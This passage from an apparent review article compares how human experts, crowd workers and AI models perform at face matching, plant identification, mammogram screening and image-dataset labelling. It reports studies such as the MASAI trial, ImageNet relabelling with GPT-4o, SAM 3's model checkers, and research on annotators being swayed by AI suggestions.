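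$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{12 \times 8}\sum_{i=1}^{12}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > d_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = d_j]\right).$$

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random same-person pair gets a higher rating than a random different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Labeller | Number of people | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
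| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Network from 2015 | | 0.68 |
| Network from 2016 | | 0.76 |
| Earlier network from 2017 | | 0.85 |
| Later network from 2017 | | 0.96 |

The networks went from student level to examiner level in two years. With 20 pairs, there are only 96 comparisons between a same-person pair and a different-person pair. The best network got about 92 of them right and the median examiner about 89, a gap too small to rank them. The network beat 73 of the 100 face specialists, but 35% of the examiners beat the network, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors.

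The largest gain came from combining a person with a network. The researchers converted the network's score to the seven-point scale and averaged it with the person's rating. One examiner combined with the best network had a median AUC of 1.0, better than two examiners combined. Without a network, four examiners or three super-recognisers had to be combined to reach 1.0. Phillips and colleagues infer that people and networks have different weaknesses, which fits the finding that they tend to mislabel different pictures of objects. But the test could not measure improvement beyond 1.0, the maximum AUC, and 20 pairs are too few to show how often such a team would fail in casework.

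Police rarely combine people and software in this way. David White, one of the researchers, explains in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that the software searches a database and returns a list of similar faces, and a person decides whether the target is among them. In an earlier study by White and colleagues, the average person made errors on half of these lists.

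Human scores were also high in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, where seven super-recognisers got 97% on another difficult set of face pairs, examiners 90% and students 82%. On candidate lists, the three groups scored 76%, 69% and 46%. The gaps between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance.

The main evidence for current software comes from the US standards agency NIST, which tests algorithms on mugshots, visa photographs and pictures from border crossings. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarises the results as of 19 October 2026, when NIST's table listed 451 algorithms, one per developer. Neurotechnology sells face recognition and takes part in the tests. NIST fixes how often an algorithm may mistake two different people for the same person, then measures how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

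| Photographs compared | False matches allowed | Same person rejected: best algorithm | Same person rejected: median algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
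| Border and unattended kiosk photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best algorithms hardly lose accuracy when people age by 12 years, but they reject about 1 in 30 genuine pairs when one picture comes from a kiosk, where many faces are tilted down or partly cut off. The lowest error rates have changed little since March 2023, when they were 0.21% for mugshots and 3.94% for kiosks. When the error is only 0.2%, even a few wrong identities in the records would account for a noticeable part of it.

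NIST tests only algorithms. In the 2018 study, examiners wrongly judged with high confidence that two different people were the same person in 0.9% of cases, but those pairs were chosen to be hard, while NIST pairs people more or less at random within each sex. The best algorithms of 2026 would probably beat most examiners on the 2018 pairs, since the best network of 2017 already did. But Wu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, found that scores on the well-known tests had plateaued and that networks still had difficulty matching photographs of the same person when their appearance differed a lot.

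### Plants

Models' biggest advantage over trained annotators was in knowing dog breeds, which a specialist should also know. *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2025) describes a contest in which 19 systems from four research teams competed with nine botanists who specialise in French plants.

A botanist and an amateur photographed plants with two smartphones in a Paris botanical garden and in the countryside near Montpellier. They looked for groups of species that people often confuse, and experts identified the plants on the spot. From about 15 pictures of each plant, the organisers randomly chose one to five, to hide some of the information. The final test had 216 pictures of 75 plants. The botanists could consult any reference book. The systems were trained on about 256,000 checked photographs of 10,000 species and 1.2 million unchecked ones from web searches.

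The nine botanists named between 61% and 96% of the plants correctly, with a median of 80%. The best system, a group of networks from the Czech Technical University, named 84% and beat five of them. Because the test had only 75 plants, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 74% to 91%, so it was roughly level with the typical botanist.

The comparison with the best botanist is clearer. The botanist's first choice was right and the system's wrong on ten plants, and the reverse happened on one. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time, though the organisers identified the best botanist only after seeing the scores. The system confused similar species of vetchling and bedstraw, and misidentified a plant photographed in bud whose training pictures mostly showed open flowers. Two of the botanist's three errors were on cultivated plants, which were outside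 the botanist's main expertise.

The result did not carry over to tropical species, which the contest moved to in 2019. The best expert got 67.5% right and the median expert 37.6%, while the best system got about 31% (*Overview of LifeCLEF Plant Identification task 2019*, 2025). *Overview of LifeCLEF Plant Identification task 2020* (2020) explains that systems have far fewer photographs to learn from for tropical countries, and that the plants there are also much harder for experts to identify.

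The networks in both contests are seven or eight years old, so the results don't show how the systems of 2026 compare with botanists. They do show that a system can match specialists on well-photographed species and fall far behind on others, a difference that a single score for "plant identification" would hide.

### Mammograms read by a model alone

Radiologists check mammograms of apparently healthy women for signs of cancer, and a biopsy confirms the cancers they find. Doctors diagnose others, called interval cancers, between screening rounds. Tests of software therefore count a woman as cancer-free only if no diagnosis follows within a set time.

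In reader studies, radiologists and a program judge the same collection of past mammograms, usually with biopsy and follow-up as the reference standard. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's practice recommendations on AI, cites a program that, on its own and without the women's earlier mammograms, did better than 61% of 101 radiologists across nine such collections. It also cites a review of 16 studies. In the review's reader studies, the pooled AUC on ordinary mammograms was 0.87 for software and 0.81 for radiologists. AUC here is the chance that a mammogram with cancer gets a higher score than one without. On tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, the pooled AUC was 0.90 for software and 0.79 for radiologists.

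The software lost its lead and performed about as well as radiologists when researchers compared it with the decisions radiologists had originally made on consecutive women in real screening programmes. Two likely reasons are that reader studies include a much higher share of women with cancer than ordinary screening, where the rate is below ten in 1,000, and that radiologists work differently when they know a case is a test.

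Comparisons with past screening have the opposite bias. Radiologists caught all the cancers found at screening, so they score perfectly on those cases. Software gets credit for flagging a cancer they missed only if the cancer is found during follow-up.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports recent results from Norway's screening programme. The latest version of a commercial AI model had an AUC of 0.928, about the same as three competing models on data from the same programme. It gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1% for an older version. It gave that score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and this was no better than the older version.

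Many interval cancers may be impossible to find. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 82 of them (69%), even in hindsight. Radiologists would label those images "normal", so only follow-up can show whether a program has detected something that people cannot.

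A model can also qualify for use on its own without beating a radiologist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which software examined 900 people with diabetes for damage to the retina, with no specialist checking its results. The software found 87.2% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy people (its specificity). Both figures met targets fixed in advance with the US regulator, and the trial did not compare the software with eye doctors.

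### Radiologists who use the model

Hospitals mostly give the software to radiologists, so the practical question is whether radiologists do better with it. In a reader study cited in *ESR Essentials*, using a program raised radiologists' AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, their sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, while they spent about the same time on each case. These gains are small, and the study again used past cases.

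The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 31 January 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, and the program helped them find suspicious areas.

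| | Radiologists with the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The program also cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial mainly tested whether it did so without missing more cancers, and the researchers had decided to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than in the control group. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result meets the condition but does not establish that the program reduces interval cancers.

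The higher sensitivity needs care too. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\%.$$

With the program, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval for that fall from −0.28 to 0.70, so even the most favourable value is half the size of the gain. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening round. Finding them earlier may make treatment easier for some women. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning their cancer would never have harmed them, and the formula counts both outcomes as successes.

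An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the program's effect on either is unknown.

MASAI tested one program in one country, but the panel cites two studies elsewhere in which cancer detection also rose. Those studies, which did not use random assignment, found increases of 17% and 18%, compared with 29% in MASAI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the program's result, and any case above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither had picked it out. This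 worked better than two radiologists alone. As in the face study, people and software made separate judgments, which were then combined.

Separate judgements matter because software can also mislead the people who use it. In experiments that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the program made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and its mistakes misled even doctors who had been taught about AI. These were smaller studies, some in artificial settings. In MASAI, radiologists did better overall with the program, despite any errors it made.

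Using AI may also make people worse at working without it. One study looked at colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes could explain the drop. If AI use did cause it, a human baseline measured today among doctors who routinely use AI could be lower than one measured a few years ago.

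## Models doing the annotators' work

Companies and research teams that build image datasets face much the same choice as hospitals. They can have a model label the images, have people do it, or combine the two. A benchmark score is not enough to decide, because they need to know whether the labels are right, how well a network trained on them performs, and what they cost.

### A second look at 1,500 disputed images

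In a trial published in March 2026, Kisel and colleagues compared GPT-4o with trained annotators. The annotators had already relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images and had rejected the original label on 2,972 that showed a different ImageNet class. The team asked GPT-4o to name every ImageNet class in each of those images, then returned the images to the annotators at random. Each image came with four candidate answers, in random order and without their sources: GPT-4o's, one from the image-text model SigLIP 2, the original ImageNet label and the annotators' own first label.

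The published results cover the images for which GPT-4o named a valid class that differed from the first label. These were 52% of the images that annotators had given one label and 49% of those they had given several, about 1,520 images in total. The shares below are calculated from the totals that Kisel and colleagues report.

| What annotators decided the second time | One label at first (about 990 images) | Several labels at first (about 530 images) |
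|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer replaces the first label | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Both are right | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| The first label stays, without GPT-4o's answer | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Neither is right | 16.5% | 3.0% |

Annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own on 52.6% of the single-label images and 49.5% of the others. They found their first label completely wrong on 50.6% of the single-label images and 8.7% of the others. On the single-label images, GPT-4o was right slightly more often than the annotators' first labels, and both were wrong on one image in six.

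These figures come from hard images, on which the annotators had rejected ImageNet's label and GPT-4o had then disagreed with theirs. They therefore don't show that trained annotators get half of all their labels wrong. The trial found about 550 first labels that were completely wrong, under 2% of the 31,250 images. The true share is probably higher, since nobody rechecked the images on which the annotators had accepted ImageNet's label.

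GPT-4o did not do well on the hard images either. It was right on 34% of the 2,972 images when scored against the annotators' first labels, and on 55% when scored against their revised labels. A dataset builder who used its answers unchecked would have mislabeled nearly half of the images, even by the revised labels.

The trial also had no comparison group that reviewed the same images again without GPT-4o's answers. Some annotators would have corrected mistakes on a second look anyway, and the trial didn't measure how many. The annotators' second answers were treated as final, and no specialist checked them.

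### Whether a model alone beats crowd workers

Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and concluded from the experience that a model alone outperforms crowd workers who lack substantial training or domain expertise. Published scores support this for some tasks and contradict it for others.

Measured against the ReImageNet labels, ImageNet's original labels score 91.4% and GPT-5.4 scores 77.6%. Replacing the original labels with GPT-5.4's would therefore have made the dataset worse. But the crowd workers who made the original labels only had to confirm a name, while GPT-5.4 had to come up with one without seeing the class list.

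Some models do better than crowd workers on animals that the workers cannot tell apart. Kisel and colleagues tested models on 159 ImageNet validation images from four classes of the weasel family, which an expert had relabelled. The original labels matched the expert's on 112 images (70.4%). GPT-4o, choosing from the full list of 1,000 classes, matched them on 134 (84.3%). GPT-4o was right and the original label wrong on 35 images, and the reverse happened on 13. If the two were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. SigLIP 2 matched the expert on 91.8% of images, but three openly available multimodal models matched on only 29% to 61%. These classes have some of the worst labels in ImageNet, so the original labels are especially easy for a model to beat here.

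A third comparison gives models and people nearly the same job, judging whether a given label is right. Guo tested whether models could audit benchmarks that nobody had relabelled, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges. Each judge saw one image with the benchmark's label and up to four alternatives that classifiers had proposed, all with dictionary definitions. It answered that the label was correct, wrong or unclear, or that no listed class was present. Guo counted a label as wrong only if both judges rejected it.

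He then compared these verdicts with ReImageNet's and with the ReaL labels of 2020, which came mostly from crowd workers' votes. The counts below are approximate and calculated from his published rates. The hard images are ones that a group of classifiers or the image-text model CLIP had consistently got wrong.

| Images | Judged by | Labels rejected | Rejected rightly | Wrong labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
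| 292 random images, 32 with wrong labels | Two models | 22 | 15 | 17 |
| | ReaL's crowd workers | 50 | 18 | 14 |
| 486 hard images, 243 with wrong labels | Two models | 194 | 167 | 76 |
| | ReaL's crowd workers | 290 | 197 | 46 |

On the random images, the models' verdicts agreed with ReImageNet's 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the crowd workers' verdicts. On the hard images, agreement was 79% for the models and 71% for the workers. The models did better because they rejected far fewer good labels, although they missed more of the bad ones. Their 92% on the random images was only slightly better than the 89% agreement that approving every label would have produced.

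This is the best support for the claim that models now outperform crowd workers. But ReaL's strict rule for accepting a label explains some of its workers' wrong rejections, and ReImageNet's annotators saw suggestions that may have brought their answers closer to those of other models.

### Wrong labels that model judges miss

Guo's judges did much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs that an older classifier had misclassified. Both judges rejected the label on 4.0% of 600 sampled images. A volunteer then labelled 200 of the 600 without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 140 of them and found 14 labels (10%) wrong. Both judges had rejected one of those 14.

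If the judges caught about half of all wrong labels, as they did on random ImageNet images, they would find so few out of 14 only about once in 1,000 tries. Their figure of 4.0% is also below the minimum that Volkov and colleagues had estimated for ImageNet-A. They used the answers that GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 shared, as they did for ImageNetV2, and estimated that at least 433 of the 7,500 images (5.8%) had wrong labels.

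The human figure is also uncertain because it depends on one volunteer, who marked 60 of the 200 images as unclear. The share of wrong labels would be 7% if all of those labels were right and 37% if all were wrong. Guo also mixed in 30 ImageNet images whose labels ReImageNet and ReaL agree on. Among these, the volunteer called none of the correct labels wrong but missed 4 of the 14 wrong ones, so the 10% figure is more likely too low than too high.

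The model judges caught 47% of the wrong labels on random ImageNet images, 66% to 72% on the hard ones, and 65% on the sketches and other pictures that the benchmark ImageNet-Hard took from outside ImageNet. They caught only 7% on ImageNet-A, possibly because people had picked out clear pictures for it by hand, which would have removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. A success rate measured on one collection is a poor guide to the next, so a team that relies on model judges needs people to check a sample of each new set.

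### Training a network on labels made by a model

Most labels are made to train other networks, so a dataset can also be judged by how well networks trained on it perform. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, applied this test to image tagging, which means listing every object in a picture that belongs to a fixed set of classes.

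They used Qwen3-VL to tag training images from two well-known datasets. They took about 82,000 images from COCO, which has 80 common classes, and about 104,000 images and 251 classes from Objects365, which has many rarer and vaguer classes.

TagLLM works in two steps. The model first goes through the class list in groups of objects that often appear together and names those it detects in the image. This usually leaves less than a tenth of the classes as candidates. The model then answers a yes-or-no question about each candidate. To avoid misunderstandings, GPT-4o clarified the class names beforehand. For example, "tie" in COCO means a necktie, not any knot, and "marker" in Objects365 means a pen.

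Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 network on each set of labels and scored each network by mean average precision. For each class, this measures how consistently the network ranks images containing the object above those without it. A perfect score is 100.

| Source of the training labels | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| The datasets' own human labels | 83.3 | about 48.5 |
| TagLLM | 82.8 | 47.1 |
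| Qwen3-VL, one yes-or-no question for every class | 80.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, one question with the whole class list | 79.7 | 43.5 |

Networks trained on TagLLM's labels scored about 0.5 points lower on COCO and 1.4 points lower on Objects365 than networks trained on human labels. The labels themselves differed far more. On Objects365, averaged over the classes, 55% of the tags TagLLM assigned were also in the human labels, and TagLLM's labels included 67% of the human tags.

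Two things probably explain why so many differences did so little harm. Networks can average out scattered mistakes, as the experiments with deliberately corrupted labels showed, and some of the differences are probably human mistakes. Xie and colleagues found that for many Objects365 classes, the network trained on plain Qwen3-VL labels beat the one trained on human labels. They attribute this to annotators' errors on hard-to-recognise objects.

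The scoring probably favours the human labels, because the same human process produced the labels for both the training and test images. On the other hand, COCO has been public since 2014, and Qwen3-VL may have been trained on its images and labels.

The human labels were also made differently for the two datasets. Eight crowd workers tagged each COCO image, and COCO kept every class that any of them reported. Objects365 employed annotators who had taken a course and passed an exam, and inspectors checked their work. The model's larger deficit on Objects365 might come from these better-trained annotators or from the harder classes, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

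Xie and colleagues estimate that a model can tag images for as little as a thousandth of what people cost, based mainly on the use of graphics processors. The estimate does not come from a measured comparison with a paid annotation team. TagLLM's first step helps lower the cost by cutting processor time to about a tenth of what asking a separate question for every class would take.

### Models that check masks at Meta

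Meta used models for a different part of the work, which is checking. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image. Each outline is called a mask. Training it took far more labelled images than people could outline by hand, so the team built a pipeline in which people do less as the models improve:

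1. One model proposes phrases for things in an image, and another, later SAM 3 itself, draws masks for each phrase.
2. A checker accepts or rejects each mask.
3. A checker decides whether the masks cover every object that fits the phrase.
4. People correct the masks wherever an object is missing.

At first people did all the checking, for 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The team then used people's decisions to train versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.2 to do both checks, judging single masks and looking for missing objects, so that people could focus on the hardest cases. This roughly doubled the speed of the pipeline, and the next phase added 122 million pairs. On new kinds of image, the model that judged masks worked without further training, but the one that looked for missing objects needed some additional examples from people.

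Carion and colleagues describe the checkers' accuracy as near human in one passage and as equal to or better than human in another. Their published scores for the whole system are more modest. To estimate human performance, they had three people annotate each pair in a test set. The presence score is the correlation between the labeller's yes-or-no answers on whether the object is in the image and the reference answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The mask score measures how well the outlines match, and the overall score is the product of the two.

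| Labeller | Presence | Masks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 65.9 | 54.0 |
| SAM 3 with the missing-object checker | 0.86 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| SAM 3 with both checkers | 0.87 | 71.1 | 62.3 |

The presence score is the closest to image labelling, and people were clearly ahead on it even after both checkers had helped the model. People score below 1 because some phrases are ambiguous, and two annotators may reasonably disagree on what counts as a "large circular shape". The checkers closed a little under half of the overall gap between the model and people.

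The team also tested whether people were still needed to label a new subject. They left all food and drink images out of training and then added them back with one of three sorts of label. SAM 3's unchecked labels helped a little. Labels filtered only by the model checkers were slightly less useful than labels that people had also corrected, but the gap closed as the amount of data grew. The checkers had been trained on millions of human decisions about other subjects, so those labels still relied on people's work.

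### How suggestions sway the people who check them

If a model labels about as well as people but makes different mistakes, the two together should do better than either alone. Volkov and colleagues draw this conclusion from the GPT-4o trial and recommend showing models' answers to trained annotators without telling them the source. In the trial, annotators accepted many corrections and rejected many bad suggestions. But the trial cannot show that their final labels were better than what people or the model would have produced alone, because the final labels were also used as the answer key. The direct evidence for combining people and models comes from other tasks, such as matching faces and reading mammograms.

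The advantage also depends on people judging suggestions on their merits, and they often don't. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 crowd workers in the United States read greenhouse gas figures from tables in company reports and checked values they were told an AI system had suggested. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong.

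Workers who had to correct wrong values engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than workers who only had to flag them. This is what one would expect if people avoid the answer that makes more work for them. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of accuracy was the worker's attitude to AI, measured in a survey a week earlier. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation.

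Reading tables differs from labelling images, but the effect of extra work could carry over wherever rejecting a suggestion takes longer than accepting it. The second pass of the ReImageNet project largely avoids this, because annotators can ignore a suggestion and keep the existing label. They are also trained and can see the class definitions beside each suggestion, so they are probably harder to sway than crowd workers. Volkov and colleagues still list nudging by suggestions as a limitation, even though the annotators do not know where the suggestions come from.

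A model's suggestions can influence annotators more when the right label is unclear. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowd workers anchored on a language model's suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous task, but leaves open whether people who know the subject would be less influenced. Some ImageNet photographs are as ambiguous as that task.

The mistakes that remain are also more likely to be the kind that networks learn. Beck and colleagues point to earlier research in which errors were more systematic when annotators corrected a machine's labels than when they worked from scratch. Quality is usually checked by having several people label the same image and seeing whether they agree. This check also becomes less reliable, because people shown the same wrong suggestion may all accept it.

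A small amount of this may be acceptable in training data when the labels cost a thousandth as much, but test sets are different. Volkov and colleagues warn that when models annotate the benchmarks that will later test them, the scores may measure how closely a model resembles the annotating model rather than how well it recognises things. A benchmark labelled only by models could not show whether models label images better than people do.
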